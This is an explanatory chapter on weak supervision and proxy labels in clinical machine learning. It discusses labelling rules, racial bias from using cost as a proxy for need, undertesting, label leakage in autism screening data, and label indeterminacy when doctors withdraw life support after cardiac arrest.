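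Among 2,704 patients with a single implant, billing codes recorded 78 repeat operations, and adding the events found in the notes raised the total to 519. Some of the additional events are probably false alarms. If the precision for repeat operations was also about 83 percent, roughly 90 of the 504 events found in the notes would be wrong.

Dunnmon and colleagues compared rules with much larger sets of hand labels. For four tasks, clinicians wrote an average of 14 rules per task to search the written reports. The end model received only the images or brain recordings. The team also trained the same type of network on hand labels for either all the training cases or a tenth of them.

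| Task | All hand labels | One tenth | Result with the rules' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 50,000 | 5,000 | No significant difference from all hand labels |
| Abnormal knee X-rays | 30,000 | 3,000 | Several points better than all hand labels |
| Bleeding in head CT scans | 4,000 | 400 | No significant difference from all hand labels |
| Seizures in brain recordings | 30,000 | 3,000 | No significant difference from one tenth |

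On average, the models trained on the rules' labels came within 1.75 ROC-AUC points (on a scale of 0 to 100) of those trained on all the hand labels. In this average, the gain for knees partly offsets the weak result for seizures. Finding no significant difference does not prove that two models are equally good, although the paper describes them as statistically equivalent.

Many rules left chest and knee X-rays unlabelled because an X-ray can be abnormal in many ways. For these tasks, the team first trained a text model on the label model's output and used it to label all the reports. On chest X-rays, this step produced most of the roughly 4-point improvement over a majority vote of the rules. For bleeding and seizures, where radiologists and neurologists use more consistent wording, a majority vote was about as good.

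Dunnmon and colleagues claim a 96 percent saving in labelling time. Clinicians spent less than eight hours per task writing the rules. The hand-labelling time is an estimate from published reading times, such as 98 seconds per chest X-ray, which comes to about 1,360 hours for 50,000 X-rays. But each scan already had a specialist's report, and labelling those reports by hand would probably take less time than reading every image again. The saving also does not transfer to data without reports. The team also needed several hundred hand-labelled cases per task to develop the rules, and labelling 300 brain recordings at the published speed of 12.5 minutes each would take more than 60 hours.

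A more recent clinical test took its labels from language models instead of rules. Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*, had language models read relevant excerpts from clinical notes and identify 13 conditions and circumstances, such as depression, chronic pain and homelessness. They then trained a much smaller model on these labels and tested it against human annotations. The smaller model had an average F1 score of 0.90, but it beat the model that had labelled its training data on only two of the 13 variables. It did not beat that model on any of five findings from chest X-ray reports.

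Here the student was weaker than its teacher, so it had less to correct. Its main advantage is being cheap for a hospital to run. Lopez and colleagues also tried labels from text patterns like those in many labelling functions, and these labels had a lower average F1 score than those from any of the six language models. A team with access to a good language model may therefore gain little from keyword rules when the answer is written in the notes.

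### Whether the method saves labels

The heart valve study used another 216 hand-labelled patients to choose settings and decide when to stop training. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) calls using such a validation set standard practice. Zhu and colleagues asked whether training directly on such labels would be better.

On eight text datasets, five methods of learning from weak labels all did better than the rules' own labels when they had a validation set of true labels. Two of the methods cannot run without such a set. The other three barely beat the rules when the validation set had only weak labels, and choosing their settings at random worked no worse than choosing them with that set. Training directly on the true labels in the full validation sets beat all five methods in almost every case.

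Zhu and colleagues then reduced the number of true labels and compared direct training with COSINE, one of the best of the five methods. With fewer than five labels per class, COSINE was better. With ten per class, direct training was ahead on three of the four tasks that classified whole texts. On the two tasks about relations between things named in a sentence, direct training often needed 10 to 20 labels per class to catch up. For finding names in text, it needed 50 labelled sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.

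Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that these datasets are too easy. Most have only a few classes, similar in size, and require no specialist knowledge. They confirmed that fewer than 200 hand labels in total were enough to match weak supervision on four of six older tasks, but their new tasks often required more than 1,000.

The two papers disagree partly because they define weak supervision differently. In the comparison with COSINE, weak supervision used the true labels only to choose settings. Zhang and colleagues also continued training the weakly supervised model on those labels. Their threshold is therefore the point at which adding rules to a set of hand labels no longer helps.

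| Task | Use of hand labels alongside the rules | Hand labels alone catch up at | Per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most text classification, 2 to 6 classes | Choosing settings | 20 to 60 | 10 |
| Relations in text, 9 or 10 classes | Choosing settings | 90 to 200 | 10 to 20 |
| Product reviews, 31 classes | Settings and training | more than 1,000 | more than 32 |
| Bank customers' questions, 77 classes | Settings and training | more than 1,000 | more than 13 |
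| Chemical and protein relations, 10 classes | Settings and training | 800, or 1,600 with better rules | 80 or 160 |
| Unfair contract terms, 9 classes | Settings and training | not reached with 200 | more than 22 |

Both papers use the chemical and protein dataset, so their results on it show the effect of the definition. Ten to 20 labels per class were often enough in the first comparison, while the second required about 80 with the original rules and twice as many with better ones. But the advantage of using rules was small long before hand labels caught up. With about 800 hand labels, accuracy was 77.8 percent with the improved rules and 77.3 percent without rules. When Zhu and colleagues allowed continued training, weak labels similarly added less than 1 percent on six of the eight datasets, given 50 hand labels per class or, for finding names, 500 hand-labelled sentences.

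The contract terms are the strongest evidence for weak supervision. One of the researchers, a law graduate student, wrote the rules after looking at 24 labelled examples. With 200 hand labels, the detailed results show an F1 score of 0.58 with the rules and 0.35 without them, although the text of the paper gives a gap of only 5 percent. More than 90 percent of the sentences belong to one class, so 200 typical sentences would include fewer than 20 examples of the other eight classes combined. This fits the earlier finding that weak supervision is the better method when there are fewer than five labels per class.

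These gains also depended on how the team combined the rules. The F1 score was 0.58 with a majority vote but 0.35 with the triplet method, no better than using hand labels alone. The count of hand labels leaves out those that the rule writers studied, which numbered 250 for some of the other tasks.

When a team has both rules and a few hand labels, it matters which cases it labels by hand. Zhu and colleagues varied how often the hand labels agreed with the weak ones. Continued training worked best when about half of the hand labels agreed, and it became much less effective when more than 70 percent did. When an expert confirms a label that was already right, the model learns little about the rules' mistakes.

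Getting ten labels per class requires reading many charts when a medical outcome is rare. If a complication affects 1 percent of patients, a reviewer would have to read about 1,000 random charts to find ten cases. When classes were unequal in size, Zhu and colleagues drew a random sample of ten times the number of classes, which would be only 20 charts here. There would be an 82 percent chance (0.99²⁰) that none of them contained the complication. Using the rules to select charts takes less reading but, as at Vanderbilt, tends to leave out the patients whom every rule misses.

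## Clinical proxies that differ from the condition they stand for

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing support and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to find candidates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year, with cost serving as a proxy label for the need for care. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of this score forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

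### Costs that understate need in one group

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Their blood pressure was also higher and their diabetes more severe.

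The reason is that Black patients generated lower costs than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, by an average of $1,801 a year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get care even when they have insurance, for example because of transport, work or childcare. They also suggest that discrimination, lower trust and poor communication with doctors may reduce the care that Black patients receive.

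A simplified example shows why ordinary accuracy checks miss the gap between cost and illness. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five then both cost $8,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly gives them the same score, so a programme with an $8,000 threshold admits White patients with four conditions but Black patients only if they have five. An analyst who compares the predictions with later costs will find no error in either group. Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem because those data contain the same distorted costs, and leaving race out of the inputs does not fix it because the label stays the same.

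To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

A better label would not necessarily raise the share to 46.5 percent, because the simulation used the patients' actual conditions in the year being predicted and never swapped in sicker White patients from below the threshold. The researchers also trained new models on different labels, which gives a more realistic estimate. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those in the top 3 percent of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

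Doctors corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that share 18.3 percent. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have made it 26.9 percent.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined costs with chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by more than 80 percent on one measure.

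The same problem can arise with other records of what a hospital does. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that predicted how long patients would stay in hospital, so that case managers could help those with short predicted stays to leave early. Patients from poorer postcodes tended to stay longer, so the algorithm would have directed this help away from them. The hospital abandoned the algorithm before using it.

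### Comparing candidate labels on a small sample

Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing scores with detailed health records. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, present a method called AEquity that looks for a similar problem in a small sample. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each patient's data and then reconstruct them. The method has three steps:

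1. Take the patients who have a given label, such as high predicted cost, and separate them by group.
2. Train the autoencoder on increasing numbers of patients from each group, and record how the reconstruction error falls.
3. Use the shape of this curve to estimate how many patients the network needs to learn each group's data.

If the estimates differ, patients with the same label probably differ between the two groups. An analyst can repeat the comparison for several candidate labels and choose the label with the smallest difference.

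Gulamali and colleagues tried this on health-cost data with 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available. Among patients with high predicted total costs, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other (2^0.47). Avoidable costs, which come from emergency visits and hospital stays, also produced a significant difference. With active chronic conditions as the label, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.16, which includes zero.

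AEquity thus favoured the label that Obermeyer and colleagues had found to be less biased. But the method measures how similar two groups of patients are, not how well the label reflects need. A label that is equally wrong about both groups could therefore pass, and a good label could fail if different diseases cause the same level of need in each group. The method also cannot suggest new labels, so it is most useful for rejecting a bad candidate before anyone trains a full model.

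### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a feature to a model can improve its predictions of a proxy label while worsening its predictions of the outcome the label stands for. Analysts often include every feature they have because one without useful information should do little harm, but this reasoning can fail when the label is a proxy.

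Suppose the construct is the number of hospital visits a patient's health will require next year, and the proxy is the number the patient will make. People who live near the hospital make two more visits a year than they need. The model already uses last year's visits, and the analyst is considering adding distance from the hospital as an input. The table shows averages for patients who made six visits last year, half of whom live nearby.

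| | Lives near the hospital | Lives far away |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the patient's health will require | 4 | 5 |
| Visits the patient will make | 6 | 5 |
| Prediction with distance | 6 | 5 |
| Prediction without distance | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The patients who live far away need more care, because they made six visits despite the long journey. They will make only five next year because a bad year caused some of last year's six. Adding distance makes the predictions match the number of visits exactly, but it ranks the nearby patients ahead of the distant patients, who need more care. It also raises the mean squared error for required visits from 1.25 ((1.5² + 0.5²) / 2) to 2 ((2² + 0²) / 2).

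In the notation used earlier, *Y\** is the construct and *Y* is the proxy. Let *X* stand for the features already in the model and *Z* for the extra one. Adding *Z* changes the squared error for the construct by

variance of *Y* that *Z* newly explains − 2 × average covariance, given *X*, of the new prediction with *Y\**

In the example, this is 0.25 − 2 × (−0.25) = 0.75, the difference between 2 and 1.25. The first term is never negative, so the extra feature helps only if the second term outweighs it. For that to happen, the new prediction must rise and fall with the construct among cases that have the same *X*.

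A model will predict the construct better without a feature if, among cases with the same *X*, the feature is positively related to the proxy and negatively related to the construct, or the reverse. The same is true if the feature has no relation to the construct but affects the prediction. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the feature. If the proxy differs from the construct only by random noise, adding information generally helps, as analysts usually expect.

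Zanger-Tishler and colleagues mainly discuss arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests would therefore give the higher risk to the person who has probably offended less.

They also tested the idea on a synthetic version of the data from Obermeyer and colleagues. Both of their models predicted future costs, but one used 150 features, including past costs and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

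An analyst can calculate how a feature relates to the proxy from the training data, but needs true labels or an assumption to work out how it relates to the construct the proxy stands for. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend obtaining true labels for a small sample where possible, and otherwise testing a range of plausible assumptions. In weak supervision, the features that need the most thought are those that affect whether a rule makes a mistake, such as the length of a patient's notes or the ward where staff wrote them.

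### Untested patients recorded as healthy

The number of chronic conditions is a better measure of need than cost, but it is also a proxy, because a condition appears in the record only if a doctor has diagnosed it. Many datasets label a patient negative whenever the record contains no positive test. The label then depends on both whether the patient had the disease and whether anybody looked for it. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn that such a label may reflect undertesting instead of disease. They use the term "disparate censorship" for differences between groups in how often patients are tested.

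Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, including 100 with an infection. The laboratory test is always right, but doctors order it less often in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients whom doctors test | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Uninfected patients whom doctors test | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Infection rate if untested patients count as healthy | 8% | 5% |
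| Infection rate among tested patients only | 31% | 53% |
| True infection rate | 10% | 10% |

Suppose two groups of patients have the same risk of infection, but doctors test patients in group B only when they strongly suspect an infection, and test patients in group A more readily. A model trained on labels that count untested patients as uninfected would learn that group B has a lower risk. Removing the untested patients would make the model learn that group B has a higher risk, because the remaining patients in group B are those whom doctors strongly suspected of having an infection.

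Undertesting also distorts the evaluation. A perfect model would flag all 100 infected patients in each group. Its precision would be 80 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B when measured against the labels that count untested patients as healthy. The 50 apparent false alarms in group B would be infected patients whom no doctor had tested. A model that had learned the doctors' testing habits could score higher than the perfect one.

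Gichoya and colleagues report that Black, Hispanic and other non-White patients are less likely to have diagnostic imaging in emergency departments. This alone does not prove that doctors miss more disease in these patients, because some of the extra scans in White patients may be unnecessary. However, pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen through the skin, can miss low oxygen levels in historically underserved patients, so doctors may not order a scan these patients need.

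Some patients never enter the dataset. Gichoya and colleagues cite research showing that bystanders are less likely to try to resuscitate Black, Hispanic or female victims of cardiac arrest. A dataset of heart scans will leave out those who die before reaching hospital. Giving more weight to patients from these groups who appear in the dataset may not help, because the survivors may differ from those who died.

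Whoever writes a labelling function has to decide how it should treat missing tests. A rule that votes negative when there is no positive result will label every untested patient as healthy. Vanderbilt's naloxone rule similarly votes CONTROL for every visit without the drug. A rule that abstained instead would stop adding false negatives, but its votes would then cover only the tested patients, whose infection rates in the example are also misleading. The most useful additional evidence would be test results for patients whom doctors had not planned to test. Even a few hundred such results could show whether the untested patients in one group were sicker than those in another.

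### Labels computed from the model's inputs

A label can also fail because the model's inputs include the measurements that define it. Many diseases have consensus definitions based on thresholds for particular measurements. Suppose a hospital labels patients with "kidney injury" whenever the creatinine level in their blood rises by at least half within a week. If the model receives both creatinine values, it only has to learn to divide one by the other. It could score almost perfectly on new patients without learning anything about kidney injury beyond the definition. It would also repeat the definition's mistakes, for example in a patient whose creatinine rose for another reason.

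Predicting next week's creatinine from this week's would be a real forecast, and a doctor might find it useful. But the latest value would probably account for much of the model's accuracy, so the analyst should compare the model with a simple rule that uses this value alone.

*Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) examines two public datasets used to train autism screening models. Earlier studies of these models reported accuracies above 95 percent. One dataset covers 1,054 toddlers and the other 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults. Each person's record contains ten questionnaire answers, some demographic details and a label for autistic traits. In the toddler dataset, the label was positive for all 728 children with a questionnaire score above 3 and negative for the other 326, so a parent could reproduce it by adding up the answers.

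The researchers combined the datasets and trained models on three sets of features. The table shows the best result for each. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Features | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Score, answers and demographic details | 1.000 |
| Answers and demographic details | 0.946 |
| Demographic details only | 0.766 |

In the second dataset, all 1,804 people with a positive label scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 people with a negative label. Ben Ammar and Karamti therefore call the rule approximate in this dataset. However, models given the score classified the combined data perfectly, which suggests that this dataset also has an exact rule. A cut-off of 7 would explain the result if all 1,076 people had scored exactly 6.

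Even the result for demographic details is probably too high. Sixty-nine percent of the toddlers have a positive label, compared with about 30 percent of the older group, so a model can beat chance by using age to infer which dataset a record came from. Knowing only the dataset would give an ROC-AUC of about 0.61, which accounts for roughly two-fifths of the demographic result's improvement over chance. The remaining information has little practical value for screening. If missing a positive case is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off for one of these models flags about 86 percent of people.

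In the audit method, CLEAR-RD, an analyst first finds the rule behind the label and checks how often the two agree. The analyst then removes the rule's inputs in stages, as in the table, and examines calibration, differences between groups and the consequences of errors. Finally, the analyst states what the label measures and what the model should not be used for. The method works best when the rule is known. If a hospital derives a label from dozens of codes and nobody documents the process, an analyst may not know which features to remove. Removing the inputs also does not turn a questionnaire result into a diagnosis, so a study of autism itself would need clinicians' assessments.

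A feature can also reveal the label because it records what a doctor already suspects. A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could appear to predict sepsis in patients whom doctors were already treating. According to Gichoya and colleagues, in a test at Michigan Medicine, the model identified only 7 percent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. It failed to flag 67 percent of all sepsis patients, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of hospital patients. The antibiotic orders were one of several problems with the model. Another was that its developers had not adjusted it to each hospital's patients and practices.

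Weak supervision always creates some risk of circularity, because rules derive the labels from the record and the end model often reads the same record. This overlap does no harm if the model's features also contain other evidence and independent reviewers check the result. The risk is greater when the reviewers rely on the same clues as the rules.

### Decisional vulnerability in emergency patients

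The August 2026 study *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* shows how hard it can be to avoid a gap between the proxy and the condition. The data came from 51,195 patients aged 65 or over at a Boston hospital. The rules for finding patients who might lack decision-making capacity used vital signs, triage urgency, mode of arrival and the main complaint. ChatGPT labelled each complaint as suggesting a lack of capacity, not suggesting one, or uncertain. A label model combined the rules' votes using expectation maximisation.

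Three clinicians reviewed the records of 2,000 patients to provide reference labels. All three agreed that 335 patients lacked capacity and that 373 had it. The other 1,292 cases were uncertain, either because the notes contained too little information or because the clinicians disagreed, and the study left them out of the test. On 284 of the remaining patients, the label model had an ROC-AUC of 0.855.

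The reviewers had relied on much of the same information as the rules, including vital signs, triage urgency and the main complaint. They also used diagnoses, which the rules did not. The authors warn that, because of this overlap, the model may partly reproduce the signals behind the reference labels. In their data, the category of the main complaint alone matched the reference label for 705 of the 708 patients with a definite label.

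This makes it surprising that the label model did not score higher. ChatGPT may have categorised the complaints differently from the reviewers, or the label model may have given the complaint too little weight. Triage urgency and arrival by ambulance both reflect how ill a patient is, so the votes based on them may agree for that reason, as in the earlier example of rules that shared a proxy. Without the complaint rule, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.788, so the model could still rank patients fairly well from signs of severe illness alone.

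The final step trained a logistic regression on the label model's probabilities. The paper uses the phrase "structured EHR features" (fields in the electronic health record) for both the regression's predictors and the sources of the rules, so the two sets very probably overlap. The ROC-AUC stayed at 0.855, while the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, improved from 0.237 to 0.224. Giving every patient a probability of 47 percent, the share of test patients who lacked capacity, would have scored 0.249.

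At the chosen cut-off, the model flagged 44 of the 284 test patients, and reviewers judged that 37 of them lacked capacity. Precision was therefore 84 percent, and sensitivity was 28 percent. The precision would probably differ in practice because the test left out patients whose capacity was uncertain. The same cut-off flagged 15 percent of the whole cohort. If the 2,000 reviewed patients are typical and the test's error rates hold, 1,000 patients would divide as follows.

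| Reviewers' judgement | Patients | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks capacity | 168 | 46 |
| Has capacity | 187 | 9 |
| Uncertain | 646 | 95 |

More than six in ten flagged patients would therefore belong to the group the test excluded. The 84 percent figure applies only to the first two rows, and nobody knows how many of the 95 uncertain patients lacked capacity.

The authors describe the work as a proof of concept and state that their labels do not measure capacity at the bedside. They call for a test against standardised bedside assessments, in which a clinician checks whether the patient can understand the options, reason about them and communicate a choice. The test would also remove most of the circularity if the assessor did not see the triage data or the rules' votes.

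### Decisions about the proxy itself

A proxy is the right label when the decision concerns the proxy itself. An insurer estimating how much money it will need next year should predict costs, including any effects of unequal access to care. A laboratory planning its staffing needs to know how many tests doctors will order, even if they order too few for some patients. Adebamowo and colleagues argue that data can be adequate only for a particular use, so the same variable may suit one purpose and not another.

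Obermeyer and colleagues accept part of this defence. Care programmes exist partly to reduce costs, and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most. Predicting cost was also standard practice, and the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms by how accurately they did it. A health system that only wanted to find expensive patients would do worse if it changed the label. The 3 percent of patients with the highest scores accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs when the model predicted cost, but 12.1 percent when it predicted chronic conditions.

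However, total cost is not clearly the right label even when the aim is to save money. These programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient whose treatment is expensive but unavoidable may offer few savings. Avoidable cost would fit the aim better, although Gulamali and colleagues found signs of racial differences with that label too. Chronic conditions are also an imperfect label, because the sickest patients are not always those whom extra nursing helps most. Measuring that benefit would require comparing outcomes for similar patients with and without the programme.

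A budget forecast can also affect the care patients receive. If a health system funds each clinic according to its predicted costs for the next year, a clinic whose patients have had poor access to care will receive less money, which may keep its costs low the following year. The forecast could then be accurate every year while the patients' needs remained unmet.

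## When treatment decides which outcome is seen

A forecast can also come true because doctors act on it. Many patients resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma on life support. If the doctors see no chance that the patient will wake, most families agree to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. In the cohort described in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, almost all deaths from brain injury followed such withdrawals. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still unclear.

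The table shows four invented patients with the same worrying brain scan. Every patient has two potential outcomes, one with continued treatment and one after withdrawal, but the hospital sees only one outcome for each patient.

| Patient | If treatment continues | After withdrawal | Doctors' decision | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Recovers | Dies | Continue | Recovery |
| B | Recovers | Dies | Withdraw | Death |
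| C | Dies | Dies | Withdraw | Death |
| D | Dies | Dies | Continue | Death |

Patients B and C have identical records, even though B would have recovered. For both, the label "did not recover" partly reflects what the doctors expected.

Suppose 1,000 patients have this scan, and 100 of them would recover with continued treatment. Doctors continue treating the 50 who seem most likely to recover, and eight do. The recorded recovery rate is 0.8 percent, so a model trained on these records predicts a 0.8 percent chance of recovery for anyone with the scan. Doctors often use a threshold of 1 percent when they discuss withdrawing treatment. If they follow the model and withdraw treatment from the next 1,000 patients, nobody recovers, which seems to confirm the prediction.

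In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) use the term label indeterminacy for cases like this, where developers have several ways to fill in a label and no principled way to choose between them. A hospital can find missed infections by testing more patients, but no later test can show whether patient B would have woken up. Adding rules does not help either, because rules that look for a death, a palliative-care note or a do-not-resuscitate order would all tend to pick up the same decision.

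### Expert estimates of unseen outcomes

One way to fill the gap is to ask specialists what would have happened. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) did this in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, a study of 2,391 comatose patients at one US hospital. In total, 620 patients regained consciousness and left hospital alive, 340 had an observed poor outcome, and 1,431 had an uncertain outcome. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of the uncertain group because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers counted their outcomes as uncertain because doctors may have limited their treatment too.

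Thirty-eight international experts reviewed the uncertain cases by video call in groups of three or four. They saw a summary of each case with the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more details from the record. Each expert then independently estimated the patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment, choosing one of seven categories from zero to more than 50 percent. The work took 1,032 expert-hours and produced 4,381 estimates.

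| Threshold for the chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts on both sides | All experts at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 518 cases | 686 cases | 227 cases |
| 5% | 988 cases | 373 cases | 70 cases |
| 10% | 1,228 cases | 185 cases | 18 cases |

The study's main result is that in 64 percent of the cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1 percent or more. This figure tends to rise with the number of reviewers. If each of three reviewers independently made the mistake of giving an estimate that high in 20 percent of hopeless cases, at least one would do so in 49 percent (1 − 0.8³). The 227 cases (16 percent) in which every expert gave such an estimate are firmer evidence that some patients could have recovered. Even in those cases, withdrawing treatment may have been right, because a family can reasonably decline a small chance of survival with severe disability.

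The experts were consistent. When they rated 34 cases again at least a year later, the median change in an expert's answer was zero categories. Elmer and colleagues also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. No expert estimated any of these patients' chances of recovery at 25 percent or less. But this was an easy test, because the presentations covered the whole hospital stay up to discharge, and all 30 patients had recovered. The test does not show whether one in 100 patients with an estimated chance of 1 percent would recover.

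The estimates may also repeat the beliefs behind the original decisions. The experts knew that the patients had died. They had also worked in a field where doctors often withdraw treatment from patients they expect to do badly. The experts therefore rarely saw how such patients would have done with continued treatment, and had little chance to learn whether they were too pessimistic. Experts from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders, perhaps because they shared the local doctors' views, though the outsiders may have been less sure about an unfamiliar hospital. If experts share the same pessimism, asking more of them would not remove it.

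### Ten ways to label the same patients

Schoeffer and colleagues tested how much the choice of label matters, using records of 2,676 patients. Outcomes were known for 1,026 of them and unknown for the other 1,650, who had life support withdrawn. The researchers trained ten random forests (models that average the predictions of many decision trees) that differed only in how they handled the patients with unknown outcomes. Six of the ten used estimates from the same expert panel.

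| Treatment of patients with unknown outcomes | ROC-AUC on known outcomes | Share of unknown outcomes with a predicted chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leave them out and reweight the others | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar treated patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use each expert's estimate separately | 0.927 | 6.7% |
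| Use the average estimate | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the highest estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use estimates only where the experts agree | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Use estimates only where all are 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with reweighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The ten models ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well, and none of the differences was significant. A developer who looked only at this measure could have picked any of them. But with a threshold of 1 percent, one model would support withdrawal for about one in 170 of the patients without known outcomes, and another for more than half.

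Reweighting is a common statistical correction for this kind of selection. If doctors continue treatment for only 10 percent of patients of a certain type, each patient of that type whose treatment continued counts as ten. The method requires that every type of patient have some chance of continued treatment, and that the data contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Schoeffer and colleagues report that neither condition holds here. Some patients had such clear signs of brain damage that doctors would practically never continue treatment, and families told doctors things that are not in the data.

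For 323 patients, 19.6 percent of those with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted a chance of 1 percent or less and another predicted more than 10 percent. Rescaling the probabilities would not remove these disagreements, because the models also ranked patients differently. The model trained on the highest expert estimates gave one patient a chance above 70 percent, while the model that copied outcomes from similar patients gave the same patient a chance below 5 percent. For another patient, the two models' predictions were reversed.

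The 19.6 percent figure comes from comparing the highest and lowest of ten predictions for each patient, and a few methods account for much of it. The model that assumed no recoveries and the one that copied outcomes disagreed this strongly on 203 patients, while the model that left out the unknown outcomes and the one that used average expert estimates disagreed this strongly on only two.

Those last two models still differed greatly at the 1 percent threshold, with 30.1 and 6.9 percent of patients below it. The second figure is also much lower than the 36 percent of cases in which all the experts put the chance at 1 percent or less. A likely reason is that a random forest averages the labels of similar patients, so a few optimistic estimates can raise the predictions for a whole group above 1 percent. The type of model may therefore matter as well as the labels when the threshold is so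 low.

### Training on outcomes and estimates together

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, kept the two kinds of label apart. Their 2,497 patients included 1,068 "certain" cases with a usable outcome and 1,429 "uncertain" ones, each with three to five estimates from the panel. They converted each estimate to a number, usually the top of its range, and averaged the numbers for each patient. They then trained a neural network to reduce

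loss = average loss on certain cases + λ × average of (prediction − experts' average)² on uncertain cases

The setting λ controls how strongly the expert estimates influence the network. A second setting, *w*, gives extra weight to certain patients who did not recover. With λ = 0 and *w* = 1, the network learns only from observed outcomes, with no extra weight for those patients.

The table compares two of the aligned networks with simpler models. Lower Brier scores are better, and the last column gives the average distance between each model's predictions and the experts' average.

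| Model and training labels | ROC-AUC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, certain cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Boosted trees, experts' averages added | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Boosted trees, uncertain cases labelled as no recovery | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |
| Network, certain cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
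| Network, moderate alignment (λ = 0.5, *w* = 8) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Network, strong alignment (λ = 4, *w* = 32) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

Without expert estimates, the network's predictions for uncertain patients differed from the experts' figures by 41 percentage points on average, and were mostly higher. Strong alignment reduced the difference to five points but made the probabilities for the other patients much worse. ROC-AUC hardly changed, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients.

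Both aligned networks did worse on the certain patients than a constant prediction would. Sixty-eight percent of those patients recovered, and predicting 68 percent for all of them would give a Brier score of 0.218. Some of the networks' error comes from *w*. A weight of 32 makes recoveries count for only 6 percent of the weighted total, which pushes predictions down even without the experts.

Closeness to the experts' estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Boosted trees that treated every uncertain patient as a non-recovery came closer to the experts' estimates than trees trained on the averages of those estimates, and the same happened with two other types of model. Most estimates were near zero, so a model can come close to them by predicting a low chance of recovery for everyone. The strongly aligned network did roughly this. It predicted low chances even for the patients to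 whom every expert gave a chance above 1 percent, and it lowered its predictions for patients who had recovered.

It would be hard to justify using the strongly aligned network at the bedside, because that would put estimates, which are opinions, ahead of observed recoveries. Shen and colleagues instead present the trade-off as a choice that developers must make according to how harmful each kind of error is.

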